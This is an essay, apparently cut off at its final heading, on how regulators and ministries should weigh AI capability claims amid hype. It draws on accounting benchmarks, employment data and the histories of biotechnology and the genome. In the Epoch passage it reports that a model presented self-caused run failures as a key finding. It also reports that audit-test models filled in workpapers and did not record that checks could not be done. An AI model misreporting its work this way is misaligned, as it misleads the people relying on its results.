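# How institutions should discount AI capability claims during periods of hype

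## What is a capability claim, and what does it mean to discount one?

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, such as translate a contract, find a flaw in a computer program or prove a theorem. Governments, regulators and safety researchers often have to act on these claims before they can test the system, and most of the claims come from people with a stake in how capable it appears. Developers and investors profit when a system seems powerful, while a critic's reputation may depend on it seeming weak. Claims are harder to judge during a period of hype, when promotion raises expectations beyond what the available evidence supports. An institution that believes every claim will waste effort, but if it believes none it will be unprepared for a capability shift, a real and sizeable change in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone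 announces it.

Suppose that a developer announces: "our model can do the work of a junior accountant." The sentence is invented, but its kind is familiar. OpenAI, announcing its model GPT-6 Astra, wrote that it "can take care of tedious tasks" such as filling out online forms and updating customer records, and gave its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, as 72.6%. A reader who took "can" to mean "nearly always does" would have trouble with the score. The accountant sentence has the same looseness, and it could mean at least five things:

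1. Single success: the model has, at least once, produced a piece of work of the kind a junior accountant does for a living.
2. Reliability: it produces such work nearly every time.
3. Ordinary use: it does so in a real office, with that office's records, software and colleagues.
4. Employment: firms will hire fewer junior accountants because of it.
5. Later model: a future version will do all of this, even if the present one does not.

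Claims about a single success, reliability or ordinary use are capability claims in the strict sense. A claim about employment is a claim about society, and whether it is true depends on managers, clients and interest rates as well as on the model. A claim about a later model is a forecast. A speaker can shift from one kind of claim to another within a paragraph, and the audience often makes the shift on its own.

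### From one success to an ordinary office

Accounting is a useful example because two groups tested models on it in 2026. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven leading models 45 audit workpapers to complete. Workpapers are the spreadsheets in which auditors record checks, evidence and conclusions, and these were typical of the ones firms assign to junior staff. Each model attempted every workpaper eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met every applicable item on a marking scheme of about ten items. A press release could truthfully report any of three results for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It met about 96% of the individual items, passed 69% of its attempts, and passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the workpapers (20 of 45).

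The gap between the last two figures shows that the model's successes cluster. If it had the same 69% chance on every workpaper and every attempt, it would pass eight times in a row only about 5% of the time, and it did far better than that. It handles some workpapers dependably, while its results on others vary from one attempt to the next. It may therefore be reliable on a list of tasks without being reliable at the whole job.

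*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models on less guided work. Its 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, are set inside ten invented companies, and the instructions leave out any method that a competent accountant would already know. The best model fully succeeded at least once in eight tries on 21.5% of tasks, and no model succeeded on all eight tries on more than 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both this and the audit test, though in different settings, and met 51.5% of the marking items here compared with 89% in the audit test. Both sets of tasks could honestly be called junior accounting work.

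Examination results are even further removed from the work of a junior accountant. Benchek and colleagues note that the older model GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional accounting examinations in 2023, which was good evidence that it could pass the examinations, but not that it could do the job. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), treats testing a narrow task and then claiming a broad ability as the characteristic fault of AI announcements. It recommends asking exactly what the speaker claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. It also distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as arithmetic accuracy), from a construct, which it cannot (such as "intelligence"). "The work of a junior accountant" looks like a criterion but is much closer to a construct.

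Even a perfect reliability score on the audit test would not show how well the models work in an ordinary office. The companies in the test are synthetic, and their designers deliberately limited the errors and ambiguities in the files. Nobody had to spend weeks getting documents from a client. Huang and colleagues do not claim that the models are ready to work unsupervised on real engagements. They found that when the information for a procedure was missing, models tended to fill in the workpaper with whatever information they had instead of recording that they could not perform the check, which would matter a good deal on a real engagement. The models' median times were seven to twelve minutes in the various audit areas, compared with the two to twelve hours that auditors estimated for themselves. But those estimates exclude senior review and the correction of mistakes, which could take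 up much of the time saved.

How well an AI system works in an office also depends on who checks its output. Stanford's business school describes research by Choi and Xie in which senior accountants stepped in when an AI system's confidence dropped. The junior staff more often accepted its output at face value, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain, and gained less from using it.

Some of the better evidence on ordinary use comes from the research group Epoch AI, which tried models on its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the models by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. The leading two met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding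 about the models under study. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's own index of capabilities, so a high place on a general index clearly did not guarantee acceptable work. This was a demanding test at a single, unusual employer, and an accounting firm might find its routine work easier to hand over.

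### From the office to the labour market, and to the next model

Employment may not reflect what AI models can do. Employers may keep people whom a model could replace, or stop hiring because they expect a capable model before any has proved itself on their premises. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs considers the wave merely delayed, while sceptics think bosses retain staff for reasons largely unconnected with output. Signals from accounting firms conflict. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) quoted the firm's US chief executive as saying that it was taking on fewer junior consultants and accountants. Two months later, *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported that the head of PwC in the UK expected the hiring of young people across professional services to recover. KPMG (2026), a rival firm, listed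 accountants among the hires behind recent US job gains in the sector. None of these reports provides evidence on whether a model can do accounting tasks such as reconciling a ledger.

Payroll records are a better guide to AI's effect on jobs than executives' statements. Using data from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In the August 2026 revision, they estimated that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with that of less exposed peers, mainly because firms hired fewer young workers. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy, and they call the figures descriptive rather than causal. The pattern weakens when they control for education,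 and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is real, but its cause remains partly open, and it doesn't show that models can now do junior accounting reliably.

Forecasts about later models cannot be tested on present ones. In May 2025, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. No benchmark score from 2026 can settle that. Shorter-term forecasts can be checked sooner. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment rate in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US survey data for June, July and August. They found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers,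 and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Fink said only "could", so the data do not strictly prove him wrong, but that is a weakness of the forecast. The finding concerns unemployment and does not change what the accounting tests showed about single success and reliability.

Failing a test of a weaker capability claim is evidence against the stronger ones, but passing it only removes one reason to doubt them. A model that cannot complete a workpaper once will not complete it reliably, and a model that fails on tidy synthetic files is unlikely to cope with a real client's files.

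### Hype, overclaiming and underclaiming

Writers on technology use "hype" in two different senses. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts any performance claim, capability narrative or system description as AI hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Theoretical support means a proof. Empirical support means well-designed, reproducible research whose result holds outside the original experiment and is described exactly. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice test should not be described as "language understanding".

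Sociologists of technology use "hype" differently, to mean one kind of promise that people make to attract attention, money and allies to a technology whose performance nobody can yet verify. Hype in this sense may turn out to be justified, and may even help bring about what was promised by attracting funding for the work. These sociologists care less about whether a promoter's statement was true when it was made than about its effects.

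Each definition has a drawback for a public body. Thais's does not distinguish a cautious engineer's unsupported remark from a billion-dollar advertising campaign, and it also covers a correct claim whose evidence the developer has kept private. The sociological sense fits the history of new industries better, but a regulator cannot wait for the outcome before deciding what to do about the promise. It is more useful to combine the sociologists' focus on promotion with Thais's test of evidence, and define hype as promotion that raises expectations beyond what the available evidence supports. A statement can then be hype when someone makes it and prove true five years later, but the later success does not show that believing it was reasonable at the time.

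Overclaiming is narrower. It means saying that a system can do more than the evidence shows, and it can happen without a campaign or bad faith. It often happens when others repeat a claim. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick, a business-school professor, added that the definition leaves out most actual jobs. The claim is fairly careful with its definition attached, but a headline that called the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence without giving the definition would be an overclaim.

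Underclaiming, the opposite of overclaiming, is saying that a system can do less than the evidence shows. Someone who concludes from the 2.6% figure that AI is useless at accounting has underclaimed. The best model in that test met 56.4% of the marking criteria, and a newer model in the audit test got 20 workpapers right in all eight attempts. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because a model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Underclaiming tends to look prudent, but the AI researcher Samuel Bowman has argued that it has its own dangers.

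### Discounting

To discount a claim is to believe it less than its speaker asks, by an amount that depends on the speaker's incentives and evidence. This differs from disbelief, which ignores whatever information the claim carries. Suppose a ministry thinks it 20% likely that any current model can do junior audit work reliably. A developer then announces that its model can, and plainly wants the ministry to treat the matter as settled. If the ministry raises its estimate to 35%, it has discounted the claim heavily but still believes it more than before.

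Discounting a claim does not mean taking a fixed percentage off it. An institution can halve a promised 40% time saving, but some claims can't be reduced that way, such as the claim that a model passed a given workpaper eight times, which is either true or false. More importantly, a flat reduction ignores differences between claims that should matter. Huang and colleagues published their tasks and marking schemes, so outsiders can repeat the test, and their score needs little discount as a score. The claim "our model can do the work of a junior accountant", based on the same score, needs a large discount because it extends to ordinary use and perhaps to employment. A flat rate would also be easy to get around. If speakers knew that a regulator took a third off everything, dishonest ones would inflate their figures by half to cancel the discount, which would then penalise only honest ones.

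The discount applies to sceptics' claims too. A professional association that declares its members irreplaceable has as obvious an incentive as the developer does, and the same two questions apply to it, namely what it gains from the claim and what evidence it has shown.

### Who speaks, who judges, and the two ways to be wrong

Laboratories make most of the claims about new models, and investors, large employers and academics repeat or extend them. Thais places researchers among the main sources of hype, partly because private companies fund so much of their field, and adds that journalists often lack the technical knowledge to correct what they hear. Critics gain an audience when a system disappoints. Safety groups have a reason to credit alarming claims, because their case for precaution is stronger if models are powerful. Test builders have interests too. Modus Audit, an audit-technology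 company, helped build the audit test, and Ramp, a financial software company and a partner in the other test, has its own accounting agent. Such interests are a reason to examine the method behind a result, but they do not make the result false.

Ministries, regulatory agencies, funding bodies, independent evaluators and safety researchers must judge capability claims. Thais observes that exaggerated marketing shifts the work of checking onto regulators and outside researchers, who often lack the access or means to do it. They can err by acting on a claim that turns out to be untrue (a false alarm) or by failing to act on one that turns out to be true (a miss). The table uses the example of an audit regulator deciding whether to write rules for workpapers prepared by a model, given the claim that models can prepare them reliably.

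| | The regulator acts | The regulator waits |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Sound action: rules exist when firms begin to depend on the models | Miss: firms depend on the models and no rules exist |
| **The claim is false** | False alarm: staff spend a year on rules for a practice that does not work | Sound restraint: staff spend the year on something else |

Overclaiming pushes institutions towards false alarms and underclaiming towards misses. The term "false alarm" can be misleading, though, because acting on a claim can also mean removing a precaution. If a regulator believed the same developer and dropped its requirement for human review, it would also be acting on an untrue claim. Errors in company accounts would then go undetected, which is much worse than a wasted year.

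The table works only if "true" refers to one reading of the claim, and the reading that matters depends on who is judging. An education ministry planning how many accountants to train needs to know about employment. The audit regulator needs to know about reliability and ordinary use, since the public expects roughly eight sound audits out of eight. A security agency asking whether a model can break into a bank's network may need to see only one success, since an attacker can fail seven times and still get in on the eighth.

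## Why do new technologies attract inflated promises?

The sociology of expectations, a field that took shape in the 1990s, treats hype as a kind of promise. A new technology needs money, staff and permission before it can show what it is worth, and people provide these because of what they expect from it. Brown and Michael argued in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that these expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has demonstrated its value but investors must keep paying. If that is right, exaggeration would persist even without boastful entrepreneurs, because it comes from the way societies pay for new technology.

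### How a promise becomes a requirement

The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente worked out the basic mechanism. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, and that this happens at different but connected levels. An invented start-up can illustrate the steps of this promise-requirement cycle:

1. The start-up makes a broad promise: AI will make auditing affordable for every small business. Nobody can test that sentence, but a ministry and two investors like it and offer support.
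2. The funders turn the promise into requirements. The ministry's grant agreement states that within 18 months the system must correctly reconcile the accounts of 50 volunteer firms.
3. At the deadline, the funders compare the results with the milestone. The system has managed 30 firms.
4. The start-up revises the promise. It now offers an assistant for human auditors and asks for three more years. The funders agree, or they leave.

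If they agree, the cycle restarts with the new promise. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes how the result at the third step can be far from the promoters' original offer, as long as it convinces someone to pay for another round. Thirty out of 50 firms might well do that.

Outsiders can check narrow promises much more easily than broad ones. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, observes that the broadest promises, such as those made for biotechnology as a whole, do not in principle face any test of validity. They lose credibility only when enough of the narrower promises beneath them fail. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer kept its past promises should therefore ask to see the milestones in its contracts, because its speeches will contain few claims that could have turned out false.

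The cycle does not always work as van Lente described it. Audétat points to projects that produced results but lost their funding because investors did not find the results attractive. Other technologies have kept their credibility and funding without delivering the promised breakthrough. Audétat's explanation is that the more attention a promise attracts, whether from enthusiasts or worried opponents, the harder funders find it to ignore. So continued investment in a technology does not show that it met its earlier targets.

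### Why promise more than anyone knows?

A team that needs money before it can produce results has to raise that money on expectations, in competition with other teams doing the same. In *Hope Against Hype*, a study of biotechnology, Brown (2003) concludes that early promises are "almost necessarily" exaggerated, since a modest one would not attract enough allies and investment. The pressure to exaggerate is stronger in newer fields because there is no record to point to.

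Competition would inflate promises even if everyone were honest. Suppose twenty teams with equally good ideas each make a sincere forecast of what they can achieve. Some will guess too high and others too low. A funder who backs the most impressive forecast will probably pick a team that guessed too high, and the promises the public hears about will be the ones that won funding.

Promoters also need people to think the project is worth doing. Joly describes how they define a problem that they can solve, then present it as urgent. In 2004 the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Technology told a conference that nanotechnology might feed the hungry and let the blind see, and that trying to halt it would therefore be unethical. Promoters may describe the alternatives as exhausted, as molecular biologists did when they presented conventional plant breeding as an old technique with little potential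 left. They may also present progress as a law of nature. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, describes what an industry achieved with a great deal of money and effort, but calling it a law makes the next doubling seem inevitable.

Brown compared scientific papers with the press releases about them and found that much of the exaggeration starts before journalists are involved. Researchers who hedge their findings in a journal will put their names to a release full of "breakthrough" and "never before". Some releases contain both the strong claims and the hedges. In January 2000 PE Corporation, the parent company of the gene-sequencing firm Celera Genomics, ended a release with a warning that words like "believe", "expect" and "potential" marked statements that might not come true. The risks it listed included uncertainty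 about the value of one kind of Celera's data. US law gives companies some protection from disappointed investors if they include such a warning, so the lawyers had a reason to be candid that the publicists lacked. An official assessing an announcement would do well to read any such warning first.

Promoters find it hard to retreat from a promise once others depend on it. Brown recounts van Lente's finding that advocates often defend a technology more loudly as its problems become apparent, because any sign of doubt could cost them support. Eventually they can't keep this up, and expectations collapse abruptly.

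### Where a ministry stands

Bakker and Budde, who studied the rise and fall of hopes for hydrogen fuel cells, distinguish enactors from selectors. Enactors, such as inventors and entrepreneurs, develop a particular technology and need others to believe in its future. Selectors, such as investors, customers and industry analysts, compare several technologies and can reject any of them. Whether hype spreads or fades depends partly on how carefully selectors choose.

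A ministry deciding whether to buy an AI system is a selector. If it has also announced a national AI strategy, it is partly an enactor, because its own reputation is tied to the promise. Audétat notes that the physicists' successes that the sociologist Ulrike Felt studied in the late 1980s were also useful to policymakers, because good stories helped to justify the funding decisions they had made. Brown gives an example from British health policy. In 2003 the Department of Health promised £10 million to revive gene therapy research and suggested that clinical licences might follow within five to ten years. Trials had stopped only months earlier because two patients in a French study developed leukaemia. The department was no longer a neutral judge of the field, though it may have had good reasons for the investment.

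Selectors also have to judge from a distance, and distance affects people's confidence. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who built and tested guidance systems had many doubts about their accuracy. Managers and officials who were committed to the missile programme but didn't produce the test results were more confident. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon were more doubtful again. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty among people at a middle distance from the work the certainty trough.

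Brown similarly found that laboratory biologists argue about whether their instruments work and what their findings mean, but most of those doubts don't reach the public. Brown and Michael interviewed members of the British regulator of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. One recalled that the technique had seemed "just around the corner", as if researchers had only to overcome the body's immediate rejection of the organ and the rest would be easy. Another admitted that many colleagues had not realised how long it would take.

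A ministry considering AI is usually near the bottom of the trough. Its officials feel informed because they read the reports and attend the briefings, but they have not watched the system fail and seldom hear from anyone who has. Cleverer officials in the same position would face the same problem. Officials could get closer to the test results by asking for the failed runs as well as the average score, and by talking to the engineers who ran the tests instead of the executives who present them, since an executive at an AI company may be as far from the results as the official is.

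MacKenzie's trough is only a tendency, and it has many exceptions. One of the British regulators partly blamed the inflated hopes for xenotransplantation on a prominent scientist involved in the work, who spoke as if clinical trials were imminent. People close to a technology may well lose their doubts if they also have to raise money for it. Distant critics' greater doubt doesn't show that they know more, since they may simply prefer another technology. MacKenzie's finding gives officials a reason to seek out the builders' doubts, but it can't show whether the builders' claim is false.

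### What the hype cycle draws

The best-known picture of inflated promises is the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner, drew in 1995. It begins with an "innovation trigger", climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and rises gently along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Each year Gartner publishes new charts that place technologies along this curve. Pollock and Williams (2026), in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of their book *After Hype*, report that Fenn first meant the chart as a warning to buyers who might adopt a technology too early. She also thought that companies could risk their survival by moving too late.

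The height of the curve in Gartner's hype cycle represents expectations, not how well a technology works or how many people use it. Gartner blurs this distinction by describing the five phases as divisions of "technological development, deployment and usefulness", which would be a different graph. There is also no settled way to measure expectations. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, note that users of the model sometimes mean expectation and sometimes visibility, and that researchers testing it have counted patents, news stories and online searches. News coverage doesn't always reflect high expectations, since a technology can also be in the news because it has just gone wrong.

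Expectations for real technologies do often rise and fall, but the full hype cycle, with its recovery and plateau, fits much less well. Shi and Herniman cite a study by Alkemade and Suurs of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of the rise and fall in all three fuels it covered. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the full cycle in Gartner's own technology data and got results that did not match Gartner's reports. The blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes an author who went through every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. That author attributes the curve's appeal to memory, because people readily recall technologies that were overhyped and later became ordinary,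 but are less likely to recall those that vanished or spread quietly.

Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science, calls a pattern a folk theory when people in a field draw it from experience, expect it to recur and use it to decide what to do next (*Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, 2006). The blog post *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006) quotes his qualification that such a theory is "not necessarily systematically checked". The hype cycle fits this description, and so does the belief that the public greets every new technology with delight and later turns against it. People who hold that second belief usually cite genetically modified crops, but according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a summary of the paper, Rip thinks the history of those crops does not fit the story. A folk theory can be useful without being a law that predicts what will happen next. For example, a manager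 who has read about the hype cycle's trough of disillusionment may be slower to sign a bad contract.

### "This is the peak, so a crash follows"

The hype cycle is a weak basis for judging claims about what AI can do, but people still use it this way. They argue that expectations have peaked, so a crash will follow, and so the claims are probably false. However, nobody can identify a peak with confidence until expectations have fallen, and many technologies do not follow the curve. Even if expectations do fall, the systems will be as capable as they were before. The chart also shows technologies becoming productive after the disappointment, so it does not support the conclusion that the claims are false.

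Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or computer code) is a recent example. In 2024, Digitalisation World's *Gartner 2024 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies highlights developer productivity, total experience* reported Gartner's view that it was "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran was describing a shift in business mood from excitement about the models to interest in uses that would repay their cost. He also said that the models of the time lacked agency, but that laboratories were quickly releasing systems that could act towards a goal. By late 2026 models were operating computers and completing audit workpapers, though not yet reliably, so it would have been badly wrong to read the 2024 announcement as a sign that the technology itself had peaked.

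*What's Behind Technological Hype?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, places AI in a single speculative bubble with blockchain, driverless vehicles, robotics and several other technologies. Investors may have paid too much for all of them, but a regulator cannot use so broad a diagnosis to determine which of them work. A company can be overpriced even if its product does exactly what the company says. The first boom in internet shares ended in a crash, but the internet continued to improve. Earlier slumps in AI funding, known as AI winters, are a stronger reason for doubt, but they have to be judged on what AI systems could do at the time.

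Enthusiasts can just as easily make the same mistake by saying that AI has reached the trough of the hype cycle and will soon become productive, or that people once laughed at a technology that later succeeded. Neither remark is evidence of how a particular model performs.

### Can hype make itself true?

Some scholars think hype is necessary to coordinate the people a new technology depends on. The technology often needs suppliers, standards, trained users and suitable regulation, and none of the people responsible wants to act alone. A shared expectation lets them act at the same time. Joly compares this with Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its depositors believe it will. In technology, a self-fulfilling belief can lead to success instead. Early belief brings in users, and a technology that would have failed with few users may succeed with many, because makers learn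 from customers, larger production runs cut costs, other firms build compatible products, and each new user may make a network more valuable to the rest.

The economist Albert Hirschman offered another defence in 1967, drawn from development projects in poor countries. He argued that planners tend to underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to overcome them. If they saw the difficulties clearly, they would never begin. What he called a "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties until it is too late to turn back, and the planners then discover that they can cope. Exaggerated promises could hide the difficulties of developing an ambitious technology in the same way.

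Critics accept that this sometimes happens but doubt that it happens often. Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea, which rested on eleven projects, against a much larger set and found that unexpectedly high costs more often came with disappointing benefits. Promises that come true can also do damage. Joly argues that heavy investment in genetically modified plants locked out ecological approaches to farming that might have had wide benefits, because an option that nobody supports early on may never become competitive. A promise that comes true therefore does not show that its promoters picked the best technology.

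Brown's main objection to hype is that promoters gained funding from it while patients and animals bore much of the harm. In the 1990s, optimism about animal organs helped justify some of the most severe experiments on primates that British law allowed. People with Parkinson's disease told Brown and Michael about breakthroughs they had followed eagerly and then never heard of again. Yet Brown does not think institutions can separate the hype from a young technology's real value, because expectations partly create that value.

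The defence of hype is persuasive about the share price of a biotechnology company, which consists largely of expectations, but much less persuasive about an AI capability claim. What investors think of a model does not affect whether it can reconcile a given ledger today. Their money may help to build a later model that can, so a developer's promise about its next model can partly make itself true. The defence therefore applies only to some forecasts, and an institution can accept it in full without believing any more of what a developer says about the system it is selling now.

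### More scrutiny of promises

Promises may meet more resistance than they once did. Pollock and Williams connect their work with Paul Martin's account of a move from valuing a technology for what it might become (a "regime of hope") to valuing it for what the evidence shows (a "regime of truth"). A drug company, for example, makes this move when its trial results arrive.

Pollock and Williams argue that the digital economy has developed a "tamed" form of hype, as opposed to the "wild" hype of a charismatic founder addressing the public. After the dot-com crash, industry analysts such as those at Gartner began to examine promises more formally. They question suppliers in private briefings, sort products into categories and rank the companies. A supplier that cannot justify a projection has to moderate it. Pollock and Williams think buyers can now use hype in their decisions instead of trying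 to ignore it, though they acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish how far this has happened.

Analysts cannot verify a promise about the future and can only judge how plausible it is. Suppliers know what analysts look for and hire specialists to coach them on presenting their products, so some may learn to pass the review without improving the product. Analysts also have their own interests. Audétat points out that Gartner's chart is part of the market in promises it is supposed to describe, and Gartner sells advice based on it. Formal scrutiny is probably better than none, but a high ranking from an analyst is weaker evidence than a test of the system.

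The clearest evidence that hype can vary even when the underlying physics is the same comes from Felt's study, described by Audétat. Between 1987 and 1989 Felt compared press coverage of high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. An important discovery had come from an IBM laboratory in Zurich in 1986. Yet newspapers in Switzerland, Germany and Austria concentrated on technical details and speculated little about applications, while the American press wrote of technological dreams and a race against Japan. Felt traced the difference largely to funding. American universities knew that they needed broad public support for their money, while scientists in the other three countries saw less need to inform a wide audience.

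Someone who judged the discovery by how heavily it was promoted would have rated it much higher in Boston than in Zurich. The same problem applies to AI announcements, because a developer that needs investment will promote a strong model heavily and has much the same reason to promote a mediocre one. Promotion is therefore about as likely when a claim is false as when it is true (a likelihood ratio close to one), so hearing more of it should barely change an institution's estimate in either direction.

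## What became of the promises made for biotechnology and nanotechnology?

Promoters made large promises for biotechnology and nanotechnology long enough ago that we can now compare them with the results. Medical biotechnology advanced rapidly in the 1970s, when scientists learned to splice genes from one organism into another (recombinant DNA) and make bacteria produce human proteins such as insulin. Nanotechnology, which became a US government priority in 2000, is the control of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Both have produced useful things, but it is harder to say whether the results matched the promises, partly because many of the promises had no date or agreed measure.

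### The "myth of the biotech revolution"

In the late 1970s and 1980s, business enthusiasts and government analysts expected gene splicing to revive a drug industry that was introducing fewer and fewer genuinely new medicines. Nightingale and Martin (2004), in *The myth of the biotech revolution*, compared drug companies' spending on research and development with the results, including patents and approved drugs, and found that results had not kept pace. According to MercatorNet's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?*, spending had risen tenfold worldwide, but regulators approved roughly as many new drugs in 2002 as they had 20 years earlier. Gene therapy, which treats disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's cells, had yet to produce a cure.

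Nightingale and Martin thought biotechnology was following the same slow, incremental path as most technologies, and that many expectations of it were "wildly optimistic". Nightingale told MercatorNet that technologies typically take 50 to 80 years to have economic effects.

*The myth of the biotech revolution* (Hopkins, Martin and colleagues, 2007) examined how biotechnology had changed drug development. According to a summary in Doornenbal's master's thesis, *R&D productivity and disruptive innovation* (2021), drug companies had once struggled to find and synthesise candidate drugs. The new methods gave them plenty of candidates but moved the bottleneck to working out which ones did anything useful against a disease. Genomics, the large-scale study of genes, may have made things worse for a while. It suggested many new "targets" (molecules in the body for a drug to act on), and companies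 began testing drugs against targets that nobody had confirmed were important to the disease. Doornenbal cites research in which drugs aimed at new targets failed 50% more often than others. Clinical trials did get shorter in the 1990s, but Hopkins and colleagues thought faster approval rules and better management might explain that.

Both papers asked policymakers to rethink policies that assumed a revolution. BioEdge's *Is the biotech revolution a myth?* quotes the 2004 paper's warning that unrealistic expectations lead to poor investments and misplaced hope, and distract people from what they already know about preventing illness. California voters, for example, had just approved $3 billion for stem cell research, and supporters of the plan had circulated an analysis that predicted a return of 120% to 236%. MercatorNet points out that the analysis itself mentioned uncertainty about "whether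 or when" the research would pay off. A note in the University of Sussex's research archive calls the paper by Hopkins and colleagues "controversial" and says that governments were slow to react to it.

The main measure in this debate, new drugs per dollar of research, is crude. Many studies do not adjust spending for inflation. Doornenbal reports that doing so halves the annual growth rate of large US companies' research spending between 1964 and 2005, from 12% to 6%. Over 41 years, that reduces a hundredfold increase to an elevenfold one. A simple count of new drugs also gives a cure for a fatal disease the same weight as a slightly better antacid. Drugs take around eight to twelve years to get from first investment to launch, so the approvals of 2002 mostly reflect research that began in the early 1990s.

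Another explanation for the flat count of new drugs has little to do with biotechnology. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, innovation in medicines has slowed largely because the old ones are so good. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper and works as well as before, so each new drug has to compete with a better and cheaper collection of existing ones. Companies could have much better tools and still produce the same number of drugs, because improving on the existing ones has become harder.

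So we would need to know how many drugs the industry would have produced without biotechnology, and nobody does. According to Doornenbal, the researcher Robert Kneller believes the total would have been substantially lower. Doornenbal is less sure, because large companies may have cut back their own risky research once they could buy promising drugs from small biotechnology firms.

Studies of how many biotechnology drugs improved treatment have reached different results. *Disappointing biotech* (Joppi, Bertele and Garattini, 2005) examined the 61 biotechnology medicines that the European regulator approved for treating patents between 1995 and 2003. It classed only 15 as therapeutic innovations, meaning they treated a disease with no effective treatment, worked better than existing drugs, or helped patients whom those drugs had failed. Another 22 had limited advantages in safety or convenience,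 and 24 were copycat products. Kneller's figures, which Doornenbal reports, are much more favourable. Of the drugs that biotechnology firms discovered between 1998 and 2007, 65% were a significant improvement on current treatments, compared with 38% of those from traditional drug companies. The two studies covered different drugs and judged improvement differently.

### The human genome

In June 2000 scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, the full sequence of human DNA. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, called it a revolution in medicine with implications that "far surpass even the discovery of antibiotics" (quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society). President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases.

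Neither leader gave a date, but the geneticists Francis Collins and Victor McKusick did the next year in a medical journal. They expected predictive genetic tests for up to a dozen common conditions by 2010, and gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. Collins had led the public genome project, so he was well informed but also had a stake in the forecast.

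Early results were disappointing, and in 2010 Collins himself described the effects of genome research on clinical medicine as modest. The first successes of medical genetics had involved diseases caused by a single faulty gene, but the most common fatal diseases involve many genes, most with tiny effects, as well as diet, poverty and other factors. Testing those genes usually adds little to what a doctor could guess from a patient's age, weight and family history.

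The later record is better, though patchy. In 2003 researchers traced very high cholesterol in some French families to a gene called PCSK9, and others soon found that people born with a broken copy have low cholesterol and little heart disease. By 2015 US regulators had approved two drugs that block the protein this gene makes. These drugs are roughly what Collins and McKusick had in mind, and they treat a common condition. But the most successful new diabetes drugs of the period came from older research on gut hormones. Gene sequencing has become routine in diagnosing rare diseases and choosing some cancer treatments.

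The 2004 "myth" paper could not have settled any of this, because it appeared four years after the draft genome, when almost no drug that began with the genome could have reached the market. Although it was good evidence about the promises of 1980, it was very weak evidence about those of 2000. The University of York's *The Impact of Genomics on Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a description of the project behind the paper, notes that all the major drug companies had already embraced genomics, though social scientists had hardly studied whether it made research more efficient.

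### False or late?

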